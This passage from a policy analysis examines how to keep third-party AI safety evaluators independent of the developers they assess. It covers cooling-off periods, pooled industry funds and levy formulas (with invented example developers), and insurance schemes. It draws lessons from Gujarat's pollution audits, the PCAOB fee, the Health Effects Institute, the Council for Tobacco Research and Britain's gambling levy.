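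People can also avoid a rule by staying below its threshold. A 2007 law barred congressional staff who earned at least 75% of a member's salary from lobbying their former employers in Congress for a year after leaving. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that staff then kept their pay below that level. The draft rule exempts people who spent ten hours or less on an evaluation, so some evaluators might record fewer hours than they worked. Evaluators and developers could make this harder by comparing timesheets with the developer's access logs.

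### The cost in talent

Charnock and colleagues expect cooling-off periods to limit evaluators' careers and make recruitment harder. They also think excluding everyone with earlier ties to a developer would be impractical, because so few people have the right expertise. They therefore emphasize disclosing conflicts and managing them in proportion to their seriousness.

One drawback of cooling-off periods is that they can make it harder to recruit people at a regulator's salary. De Chiara and Schwarz note that people may accept modest pay at a regulator because they expect to earn more later. Patent examiners with two years' experience, for example, earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn as much as $160,000. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that talented people might never join the patent office if they couldn't later move to the jobs that suited them best, and say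 that their results alone don't justify a cooling-off period. deHaan and colleagues likewise expect that the SEC would have to pay its lawyers more, or hire weaker ones, if it stopped them from moving to private firms.

With the invented figures, a year's delay makes the developer job worth $140,000 less to an evaluator. If a new recruit has a one-in-three chance of later wanting to join a developer they have just assessed, the rule costs them roughly $47,000 on average. Spread over three years in the evaluation job, that is about $16,000 a year, or 6% of a $250,000 salary. An employer could offset this with a raise.

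But this assumes that the developer will still want the recruit a year later. That is a fair assumption if the developer is hiring for skill, but much less so if it is returning a favour. A company that wants a talented researcher in 2028 will usually still want them in 2029, whereas a lenient report is of little use to it a year after publication. This difference is the best argument that a wait does more good than harm. Technical skills in AI do date quickly, though, and somebody who spends the year on analysis tools may fall behind people who have been training models.

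A cooling-off period could also reduce the incentive to do good work. Kempf expects a broad ban on moving to banks to reduce analysts' effort more than a ban covering only banks whose deals they had recently rated. Under the narrower ban, analysts could still hope to impress other banks.

A narrow ban fits AI less well because there are so few developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If everyone who worked on the report had to wait a year before joining any of those companies, the rule would close off most of the best-known employers in the field. It would be better to base the wait on whose systems each person judged. METR could then divide the work so that someone who assessed only Google's models could join OpenAI immediately. People who wrote the overall conclusions would still have to wait a year before joining any of the four.

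A cooling-off period may also hurt the public, because an evaluator who has spent months finding weaknesses in a developer's safeguards may be the best person to repair them. De Chiara and Schwarz acknowledge that society can benefit when regulators take their expertise to the companies they regulated. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, found that firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing someone who had left a federal agency within the previous two years, which they consider consistent with that person's knowledge being valuable. But even during a cooling-off period, the evaluator's organization can give the developer its findings, and a developer that needs help urgently can ask the evaluation team to explain them.

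A cooling-off period may even make developers more willing to open their training systems to outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues argue that, if the restrictions on joining competitors were strong enough, embedded evaluators could be less likely to carry secrets to a rival than the developer's own employees, who may be able to move there directly. But this benefit depends on a ban on joining competitors, which would make the recruitment problem much worse.

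### Waits for people who join evaluators

The evidence is weaker for the reverse rule, which bars a developer's former employees from evaluating it. deHaan and colleagues examined a smaller set of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases and found no systematic evidence that SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms were more lenient. This result is only mildly reassuring because the sample was small and the lawyers had worked for firms that defended companies, not for the companies they later prosecuted.

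A cooling-off period for people moving from developers to evaluators also deprives evaluators of inside knowledge while it is current. Someone who left OpenAI last month knows which internal dashboards matter and which safety claims colleagues doubted, but much of that will be out of date in a year. The draft rule preserves some of this knowledge by letting recent employees answer the evaluation team's factual questions. They could also suggest where to look, as long as others interpreted the results.

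If a staff shortage forced an overseer to relax one of the two waits, it should shorten the one for people joining evaluators, perhaps to six months. The bans on judging one's own earlier work and on keeping shares in the developer should stay, because those conflicts are more definite than loyalty to old colleagues.

### Narrower rules and alternatives

Some would prefer to restrict only the leaders of an evaluation, as the American rule for bank examiners does. This would leave most staff free to move, so it would deter fewer recruits. But junior researchers can shape the findings too, and evaluators could name as leader someone with no plans to leave, much as congressional staff kept their salaries below the level at which their restriction applied.

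The wait could also be shorter. The studies of analysts offer some support for a full year, because Lourie and Kempf both found bias in the last year before the move. But those analysts faced no waiting rule of this kind, and an evaluator who knew about the wait might bias an earlier report instead. The studies also don't show whether a six-month wait would deter fewer people than a twelve-month one.

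Paying evaluation staff more would directly reduce the incentive for shading. In the example, halving the pay gap would cut the expected gain from shading to $70,000, a much larger drop than a one-year wait achieves through delay alone. Higher pay would also help with recruitment. But at an evaluator with 35 staff, an extra $175,000 each would cost about $6.1 million a year, and staff could still expect to gain from shading.

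Reviewing the work of people who leave looks more promising. In the last row of the table, raising the chance of discovery from 5% to 15% makes shading unprofitable without anyone having to wait. The large accounting firms already have to review the work of staff who negotiate for jobs with a client. An evaluator could go further and review all of a person's work on a developer in the year before they joined it. The possibility of such a review would also discourage shading by people who had never spoken to a recruiter.

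Review works best where there is a right answer to compare with. A colleague can find an omitted failed test in the logs, but may miss the bias in a generous reading of ambiguous evidence because the report seems reasonable. Moody's had a separate team that adjusted ratings after analysts issued them, and Kempf used those adjustments as one measure of accuracy. For an AI evaluation, a second person could judge the overall risk from the same evidence before seeing the first person's conclusion. This would take days of an expert's time, but would be needed only for the judgements that are hardest to check.

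Even a careful second opinion would not help if both reviewers hoped to work for the developer. A cooling-off period applies to both, so it is worth keeping for anyone who helps decide the overall conclusion. People who only ran tests with clear answers could be exempt if someone else had repeated a sample of their tests. At a small evaluator, that exemption might let half the team join a developer without waiting.

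## How a common industry fund would collect money and choose evaluators

Disclosure rules and cooling-off periods still let a developer pay its own evaluator, as Anthropic does with the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Accenture's AI firm Faculty will lead work that includes attacking Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

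Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*) reports that the company will pay for the work directly for now, although it thinks the money should come from a pool or from governments.

Accenture's fees from Anthropic are probably a smaller threat to its independence than its business selling Claude. Accenture earns roughly $70 billion a year, so it could lose the fees without much harm, but a report that Claude was unsafe would damage a product it sells. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell Claude to large organisations. They planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, and Anthropic described Accenture's use of its programming tool, Claude Code, as its largest deployment ever.

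Accenture fails the AI Evaluator Forum's test of having no other significant business with the developer. In an open letter published on the day of the Accenture announcement, the Forum also calls for funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report. Five years of spending might give Accenture some of that security, but only if Anthropic couldn't cancel it.

Pooled funding would end Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture but leave their joint business group in place. Someone other than Anthropic would have to choose the evaluator to address both ties.

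### Four separate decisions

Setting up a common fund, so that no developer pays its own evaluator, involves four decisions, which people often treat as one:

- Who pays in: every developer above a certain size, or only volunteers, perhaps with help from philanthropists.
- Who sets the budget: the developers, the fund's administrator, a legislature or a fixed formula.
- Who selects the evaluator: the developer under assessment or a neutral body.
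- Who approves the scope: which models the evaluator may test, by what methods, with what access, and what it may publish.

Pooling the money changes only the source of the payment. Suppose Corvane, the invented developer, and its rivals pay into a fund, but each still picks its own evaluator. Larkfield, the small invented nonprofit, is assessing Corvane and hopes for another contract next year worth $2 million. It expects a 90% chance of getting the contract after a lenient report and a 40% chance after a harsh one. A lenient report is therefore worth $1 million more to Larkfield in expected revenue than a harsh one, whether the money comes from Corvane or the fund.

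If an administrator instead drew next year's evaluator by lot from five qualified organisations, Larkfield's chance of being chosen would be 20% whatever it wrote, so leniency would not help it get the work. This would be true even without a pool, as long as Corvane had to pay a fixed fee to whichever evaluator the administrator sent. Neutral selection removes much more of the conflict of interest than pooling does, although pooling stops a developer from withholding a fee or offering a bonus.

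### Assigning evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them and assign them to developers. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the audits, partly so that new firms could afford to enter the market. The proposal compares this with crash tests for cars and audits of listed companies, and objects that AI safety claims still rest on tests by the developers themselves or by vendors they choose.

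Certificates of independence would be especially useful to such a clearinghouse. Before each assignment, it could exclude evaluators who lack the right skills, then those with a disqualifying tie to the developer, and choose among the rest at random. Accenture would be excluded from evaluating Anthropic but might remain eligible to evaluate another developer. Excluding evaluators with disqualifying ties in advance would spare readers from having to guess how much to discount the report.

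The field may be too small for a real lottery. If only one organisation could test well for scheming, Corvane would know who was coming, and both sides would know they would meet again the next year. The clearinghouse could use some of its fees to build up a second organisation. It would also have to balance independence against experience, because a new team needs weeks to learn a developer's systems. Two-year assignments, followed by rotation, would mean that a new team did not have to learn those systems for every model.

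A bigger weakness is that the fees are voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad report can stay out. Lawmakers could give developers a reason to join by accepting an audit as proof of compliance only if the auditor was assigned rather than chosen by the developer.

The proposal relies on private auditors partly in the expectation that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, will erode federal agencies' expertise and independence. But a federal clearinghouse would also face political pressure, and an administration could use it to send friendly evaluators to favoured companies. A proposal in Lawfare for an industry body to govern frontier AI has a better safeguard. The body's board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Developers would elect the members who held the industry's seats. That is reasonable for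 a body that writes technical rules, but those members should have no part in choosing evaluators for the companies that elected them.

### Setting the size of the levy

In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press that the budget be set by formula. They modeled their plan on the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it became the first TÜV.

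Under the plan, each developer would pay perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. For the top companies, that came to about $10 million to $50 million each, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. The fund would select and pay the evaluators and rotate them after a set period. To qualify, an evaluator would need a record of finding weaknesses in models and good security of its own. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

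With a fixed percentage, the fund would not have to negotiate with developers each year, when they could punish it for the previous year's findings. But $50 million, the top of the range, may be too little for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's expected spending with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, four times as much.

Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the levy. It is highest at companies that own data centres, but Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power. A developer that rents could train a very capable model and pay little. Revenue and computing power are more promising bases, although they would divide the cost among developers very differently.

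Suppose five developers share a fund. Evaluating each one costs $40 million a year, which pays for several teams, so the fund needs $200 million a year. The table shows how much each developer would pay if the fund split that bill in proportion to AI revenue, computing power used for training, or an equal mix of the two.

| Developer | AI revenue | Share of computing power | Bill by revenue | Bill by computing power | Bill by equal mix |
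|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvane | $60 billion | 35% | $120 million | $70 million | $95 million |
| Brightmoor | $25 billion | 30% | $50 million | $60 million | $55 million |
| Ostrel | $10 billion | 15% | $20 million | $30 million | $25 million |
| Quillon | $4 billion | 5% | $8 million | $10 million | $9 million |
| Tarnbeck | $1 billion | 15% | $2 million | $30 million | $16 million |

Revenue is the easier basis to check because accountants already audit it, though a company with other businesses would have to separate out its AI income. But Tarnbeck, a young company that trains huge models and sells little, would pay only $2 million. A developer would also pay nothing extra for keeping its strongest model for internal use, even if that model was the most dangerous in the industry.

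A levy based on computing power would follow the scale of the models more closely, but it would take 3% of Tarnbeck's revenue and about 0.1% of Corvane's. Developers also tend to keep their computing figures secret, so the fund would need access to data centre records. The equal mix is a reasonable compromise. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government insurance programme for developers that train models above a threshold of computing power, and a similar threshold could exempt small companies from the levy.

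Corvane would supply 60% of the money under the revenue formula and 35% under the computing formula. If votes were proportional to contributions, it could outvote everyone else under the revenue formula and would need only Brightmoor's support under the computing formula. The fund could cap each developer's share at 40% of the total, but under the revenue formula this would cut Corvane's bill to $80 million and raise everyone else's by half. It is better to charge Corvane its full share and give it no vote on evaluators.

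### When the largest payer leaves

Suppose the fund is voluntary and divides its bill by revenue, and Corvane leaves after a harsh report. The fund loses $120 million a year but saves only the $40 million that it spent on evaluating Corvane. To pay for the other four evaluations, it has to double the remaining members' bills. Brightmoor then pays $100 million, although it could hire an evaluator of its own for $40 million. If each developer leaves once it could save money by doing so, the fund collapses as follows (bills in millions of dollars):

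| Developer | All five stay | Corvane leaves | Brightmoor leaves too | Ostrel leaves too | Quillon leaves too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvane | 120 | – | – | – | – |
| Brightmoor | 50 | 100 | – | – | – |
| Ostrel | 20 | 40 | 80 | – | – |
| Quillon | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | – |
| Tarnbeck | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 40 |

Corvane would face this temptation even without a harsh report, because from the beginning it pays three times what its own evaluation costs. Charging every developer $40 million would remove the temptation, but that would be 4% of Tarnbeck's revenue.

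Real developers might not leave so readily. Quitting would look bad, large developers probably need more evaluation than small ones, and Corvane might think it worth paying to have its rivals tested. But even if Corvane stayed, an administrator who knew it supplied 60% of the budget would have a reason to assign it a lenient evaluator, so a voluntary fund can recreate the dependence it was meant to end.

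Long notice periods would help. If members had to give two years' notice, Corvane would owe another $240 million and face two more rounds of evaluation after announcing that it was leaving. Both the clearinghouse's opt-in fees and the AI Assessment Fund would need a similar rule, because neither proposal forces developers to pay.

If the law made the fund compulsory, Corvane would still owe $120 million after a harsh report and have to admit the next evaluator. It could avoid these obligations only by giving up its business wherever the law applied. But it could still lobby for a smaller budget, book its AI revenue under another business, or withhold payment while it challenged the levy in court. A reserve equal to the largest member's yearly bill would cover the missing payments during a dispute of about a year. That reserve would be $120 million under the revenue formula and $70 million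 under the computing formula.

If Corvane went bankrupt, the other four contributors would have to pay double the rate for their own evaluations, even if the fund were compulsory. But they couldn't then leave, so the fund would continue.

### Who runs the pool

AI developers already have a small pooled fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists it at more than $10 million. That is about what the AI Assessment Fund would collect in a year from one company at the bottom of its range. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, as did three philanthropic organisations and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

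The AI Safety Fund gives research grants and doesn't assign evaluators to developers. When it began in October 2023, a nonprofit called the Meridian Institute ran it, advised by a committee that included experts from AI companies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The first grants, in 2024, went to researchers whom the fund had approached. The fund would support research only on models that developers had already deployed, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, so it couldn't have paid for testing a model before its release.

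In a second round, the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 of over 100 applicants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists among them Apollo Research, for tools to detect scheming, and Faculty, for automated tests of biological risks. Faculty now leads Accenture's work at Anthropic, and Apollo works inside OpenAI, so each has received money from a fund that the developer it assesses helped to finance. One developer could hardly use such a grant to pressure either evaluator, but a disclosure form should still include the grant.

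In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, began to manage the fund itself. The remaining money will go to narrow research projects. The plan in Tech Policy Press cites Meridian's role as a precedent for a nonprofit administrator, which would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. Meridian's closure shows how easily a fund can lose that protection, so the founding documents of a larger fund should name a successor administrator from outside the industry.

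Bak-Coleman doubts that placing a nonprofit between companies and their evaluators removes the companies' influence. His doubt is justified if the companies can replace the nonprofit's directors, cut its budget or reject its choice of evaluator. If they can do none of these things, they lose most of their financial influence. Some remains because an evaluator may still hope for a job at the developer, and a common fund gives every evaluator a stake in the whole industry's prosperity.

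That stake matters most when setting the standards that models must meet. In the example, if a strict standard reduced every developer's revenue by a tenth, a levy at the same rate would bring in $20 million less. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, recommends separating the writing of safety specifications from evaluation, and funding the specifications only from outside the industry. This division is sensible because writing standards costs far less than testing every model, so taxpayers or foundations could afford it.

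### Who approves the scope

An administrator could assign an excellent evaluator to Corvane and still learn very little if Corvane gave the evaluator only two weeks with a finished model. Developers have fought hardest over what evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared findings could reveal trade secrets.

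Money cannot settle a dispute over access or redactions, but a fund has more bargaining power than a single evaluator. METR set a high bar for contesting redactions because it needed to stay on good terms with developers. A fund could make access a condition of membership, demand the same terms from every developer and contest redactions on the evaluator's behalf. Bak-Coleman fears that evaluators will soften their findings to be invited back. They would have less reason to do so if the developer had to accept whomever the fund sent.

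The administrator should decide the scope of each evaluation after hearing from the evaluator and the developer. The developer could object on grounds of security or customers' privacy, and the administrator would publish the objection along with its decision. To make these decisions, the administrator would need technical staff, whom it would have to recruit from the same small field as evaluators and developers do. It should also hold back perhaps a tenth of the budget so that an evaluator that finds something alarming in the last week can pursue it.

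### Letting insurers choose and pay

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, shares this objection to developers choosing their evaluators but proposes a different remedy. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the leading proposals for independent verification organisations would let developers select and pay the bodies that certify them. LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would pay for the assessment of a developer's risks and rely on it to set the premium.

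Having an insurer choose the evaluator is attractive because the insurer loses money if the assessment is wrong. Suppose an insurer covers Corvane for up to $2 billion, and a lenient evaluator understates the yearly chance of a full claim by one percentage point. The insurer then undercharges Corvane by an average of $20 million a year, which gives it a good reason to find a more careful evaluator. An administrator who spends other people's money has no such incentive. An insurer that exaggerated the risk could also lose Corvane's business to a cheaper competitor.

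An insurer that covered most of the industry would have a further reason to pay for safety. LawAI compares it to a company that insures a whole neighbourhood against fire. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, a benefit that the homeowner ignores but the insurer gains from. An insurer of several developers might likewise pay for research that made all their models safer.

The insurer's incentive weakens for the worst disasters. If Corvane's model caused $500 billion of damage, the insurer would lose only $2 billion, so it would have little reason to distinguish a large accident from an enormous one. Trout's programme would make the government the insurer and charge each developer according to its risk. The government could cover larger losses, but Trout concedes that even a government couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe.

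Insurers may not want the business either. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked the government to let them limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards they describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify customers' security.

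These difficulties mostly concern the many businesses that use AI. There are only a handful of developers, so an insurer could examine them much more closely and refuse to cover any that kept its evaluators out. But it would have few past accidents to base a price on. Developers would also choose their insurer, so an insurer that wanted their other business might accept a lenient assessment and hope that no claim arrived for years.

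Developers could also insure one another. A proposal in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make each developer bear part of the cost of a catastrophe that another caused. Developers might respond by setting up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done. Brightmoor would then want Corvane to have a strict evaluator, because Brightmoor would have to help pay for any catastrophe that resulted from a problem the evaluator missed. A levy does not give Brightmoor that motive. But the mutual's members would still share an interest in hiding problems that might bring regulation on all of them, so an outside body should choose the evaluators here too.

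## What other industries show about pooled funding

Most of the case for a common fund in AI is theoretical, but researchers have tested a similar arrangement with factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state pollution regulator in Gujarat. The auditors were paid from a pool and audited plants that had not chosen them.

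### Pollution audits before the experiment

From 1996, Gujarat required many of its most polluting plants to have a yearly audit by an outside firm, which was supposed to measure air and water pollution on three visits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, but the scheme had formal safeguards. The regulator certified audit teams and had to recertify them every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose the right to do audits if it filed a false report.

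Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors were apparently skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers sent independent engineers to repeat the measurements at plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7% of plants as above the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. A suspiciously high share of the auditors' readings, 73%, were just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant had complied.

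Gujarat already had certified auditors, rotation and a penalty for lying. These measures achieved little while plants could choose a lenient auditor and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work.

### What the experiment changed

The sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, that had to have this kind of audit. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

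- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

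Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

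Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the experimenters' research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the 0.21 estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Water pollution fell by more than the average, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

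Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. The benefit estimate depends mostly on uncertain figures for the harm that pollution does.

### A package of reforms

The experiment can't show the effect of pooling alone, because every plant in the new system got random assignment, pooled pay and repeat checks together. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately.

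The study has weaker evidence about two parts of the new system, the accuracy bonuses and the checks by engineers. When the bonuses began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. Near the end of the study, engineers began to check plants under the old system too, and auditors who had recently been checked reported more accurately at those plants.

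There is no similar evidence for the pool. Duflo and colleagues doubt that fixed pay from a pool would work without random assignment, because plants would still look for auditors likely to favour them. Random assignment without a pool, where a plant pays a fixed fee to an auditor it didn't choose, might have worked nearly as well.

The researchers paid for the pool with money they had raised for the study. The plants contributed nothing, so the experiment did not test whether an industry would keep paying for auditors who exposed it.

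Gujarat extended the reforms to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software assigns auditors at random, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed price for the audit. This is close to the reverse combination, although J-PAL gives no figures on the accuracy of the statewide audits.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also require auditors to be assigned at random. Auditors must qualify through an examination or, for a limited time, through experience. They may not audit a project if they have a financial interest in it, if a close relative owns or runs it, or if they would be reviewing their own work. Before each job, they must submit a signed undertaking similar to a certificate of independence.

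India's environment audit rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. One clause also refers to audits that the company itself assigns, which seems inconsistent with assigning auditors at random. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a post on the Indian legal blog Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

### A compulsory fee for audit oversight

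Section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets the PCAOB, which oversees American auditors, charge a yearly fee to listed companies and to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities. A listed company's share depends on its market value, and the smallest companies pay nothing. Companies can hardly refuse to pay, because an auditor may not give a clean opinion to a company whose fee is overdue.

The fee pays for inspecting auditors, writing standards and punishing misconduct, while companies still hire and pay their own auditors directly. It is therefore a precedent for funding the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose, but it provides little evidence on whether a pool should pay evaluators.

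Thousands of companies pay the fee and none of them can cut it, but the SEC can, because it must approve the PCAOB's budget every year. In January 2026 it approved $362 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the fee by 18.4% to $306 million, according to CFO Dive, a trade publication. It also cut the chair's pay by 52% and that of other board members by 42%. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* reports that the PCAOB expected its staff to shrink from 864 to 817 over the year.

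The cuts have continued. In August the PCAOB was planning to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November its board approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs SEC approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The PCAOB came closer to disappearing in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have folded it into the SEC, but the Senate dropped that provision.

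One reasonable argument for this control is that a body that can charge companies a compulsory fee needs someone to limit that fee. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, who called the control "a crucial check" on the PCAOB's authority over audit firms and likened the fee to a tax. However, whoever limits the fee can also use that power to weaken the body.

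### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), founded in 1980, is the most encouraging example of an industry paying for research that may hurt it. It studies how air pollution affects health. Its main sponsors are the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates vehicle emissions, and the companies whose vehicles the EPA regulates.

The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 19 makers of cars, trucks and engines among the institute's sponsors. None of the directors it names works for one of these companies or for the EPA. One committee of outside scientists oversees the research and another reviews the results.

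HEI's best-known work tested this independence. In 1997 the EPA set limits on fine particles, relying on two large studies that had linked them to early deaths. Industry groups and lawmakers questioned the studies, and HEI had independent researchers reanalyse the data. Their 2000 report confirmed the original findings, although carmakers were paying part of HEI's costs and stood to face stricter rules.

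The Health Effects Institute (HEI) probably finds it easier to stay independent because its two sponsors, carmakers and the EPA, want different things. Carmakers would object to research that exaggerated the danger of air pollution, and the EPA would object to research that played it down. HEI also studies pollution in general and does not decide whether a particular company's engine may go on sale. An AI developer waiting for a verdict on its new model would have a stronger reason to interfere than carmakers do.

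HEI is still operating, and in November 2026 it was taking applications for research awards and fellowships (HEI, 2026). But its finances have weakened. HEI says it typically gets balanced funding from the EPA and the motor industry. In the year to June 2025, the EPA's grant for HEI's main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The EPA's payments for separate research on energy rose from $2.4 million to $5.1 million, so HEI's total income grew slightly. But HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received, and its net assets fell by 30% to $5.9 million.

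If most of the industry's money goes to the main programme, carmakers now pay for much more of it than the EPA does. This matters even if nobody intended it, because HEI's reputation depends on balanced funding from the two. The grants database HigherGov lists an EPA award to the same programme under HEI's 2025–2030 plan, which may restore some of that balance.

### The Council for Tobacco Research

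In 1954, American tobacco companies set up a joint research committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Experiments in which cigarette tar gave mice tumours had recently frightened smokers, and the companies promised to find out whether smoking was harmful. The council spent roughly $300 million on research over four decades.

The council had some of the features people recommend for a common fund. Several competitors financed it, and a board of outside scientists awarded most of the grants. Many grantees did respectable work. *What Scientists Funded by the Tobacco Industry Believe about the Hazards of Cigarette Smoking* (Cummings and colleagues, 1991) found that nearly all the grantees who answered a survey thought smoking caused serious disease.

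The council still helped the companies, because its existence let them tell the public that whether smoking caused disease was an open question. It funded a great deal of basic research on cancer and other diseases, much of which had little to do with cigarettes. The companies' lawyers also picked some "special projects" without the scientific board's review, partly to find evidence and witnesses for lawsuits. The companies agreed to close the council as part of their 1998 settlement with the states. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that they had conspired to deceive the public and that the council had been part of the scheme.

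Pooling stopped any one company from controlling the research, but the companies all wanted the same thing and kept enough control over the research questions to get it without needing to bribe scientists.

### Britain's gambling levy

Until 2025, gambling companies in Great Britain had to help fund research, prevention and treatment for gambling harm, but they could decide how much to give. Some gave as little as £1. Most of the money went through a charity, GambleAware, whose critics said its reliance on industry donations compromised it.

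In April 2025 the government replaced the donations with a compulsory levy on each company's gross gambling yield, which is what customers stake minus what they win. Online operators pay 1.1%, casinos and high-street bookmakers pay 0.5%, and most other businesses, such as bingo halls, arcades and lotteries, pay 0.1% or 0.2%. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year.

The Gambling Commission, which licenses the industry, collects the levy and can take away the licence of a company that doesn't pay. Half of the money goes to treatment through the health service, 30% to prevention and 20% to research, which a public research funder commissions. The companies have no say in who receives the money.

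The gambling levy is a precedent only for collecting and distributing money, because it doesn't pay anyone to inspect gambling companies. Its varying rates are worth copying. An AI levy based on revenue could set a higher rate for developers that train the most powerful models.

The table compares the five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who controls the money | How secure the money is |
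|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Funders of the study | Researchers | Guaranteed for two years only |
| US audit oversight fee | Listed companies and broker-dealers, by law | The PCAOB, subject to the SEC's approval | Payers can't refuse, but the SEC can cut it |
| Health Effects Institute | The EPA and carmakers, by choice | An independent board | Either side can pay less |
| Council for Tobacco Research | Tobacco companies, by choice | The companies, with outside scientists choosing most grants | Secure while it was useful to the companies |
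| British gambling levy | Licensed gambling companies, by law | The government and public bodies | Lasts until the government changes the rules |

### Developers' shared interest in mild findings

The tobacco council shows how badly a common fund can fail when all its members want the same findings. AI developers would all lose if evaluators convinced the public that the most capable models were too dangerous to release, even though the developers compete fiercely and one might welcome a harsh report on a rival.

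HEI also takes money from an industry with a shared interest, yet it published a finding that the industry didn't want. It differs from the tobacco council mainly in that a government agency with opposing interests provided much of the funding, and sponsors could not bypass the scientists to direct projects. An AI fund could copy both features by adding public money and barring developers from choosing evaluators or research questions. It should also have to publish every assessment, with only narrow redactions, because a fund that could withhold reports would be useful to developers in much the same way as the tobacco council was to cigarette makers.

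These rules would not remove AI developers' shared interest in avoiding evaluation. Industry in Gujarat sued to overturn the whole audit requirement, and lost. AI developers who could no longer influence their evaluators would probably lobby harder against evaluation.

### Starving the fund

The PCAOB's fee and the gambling levy suggest that compulsory payment mostly stops companies from withholding money from a fund they dislike. Under the old gambling rules, a company could meet its obligation by paying £1. Now it risks losing its licence if it doesn't pay the full amount.

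Politicians can also cut a fund's income, and developers can lobby them to do it. The PCAOB lost almost a fifth of its fee in one year although no company refused to pay, and HEI lost half of its main government grant while carmakers' contributions held steady. Public money makes a fund less dependent on industry, but it also makes its budget depend more on election results.

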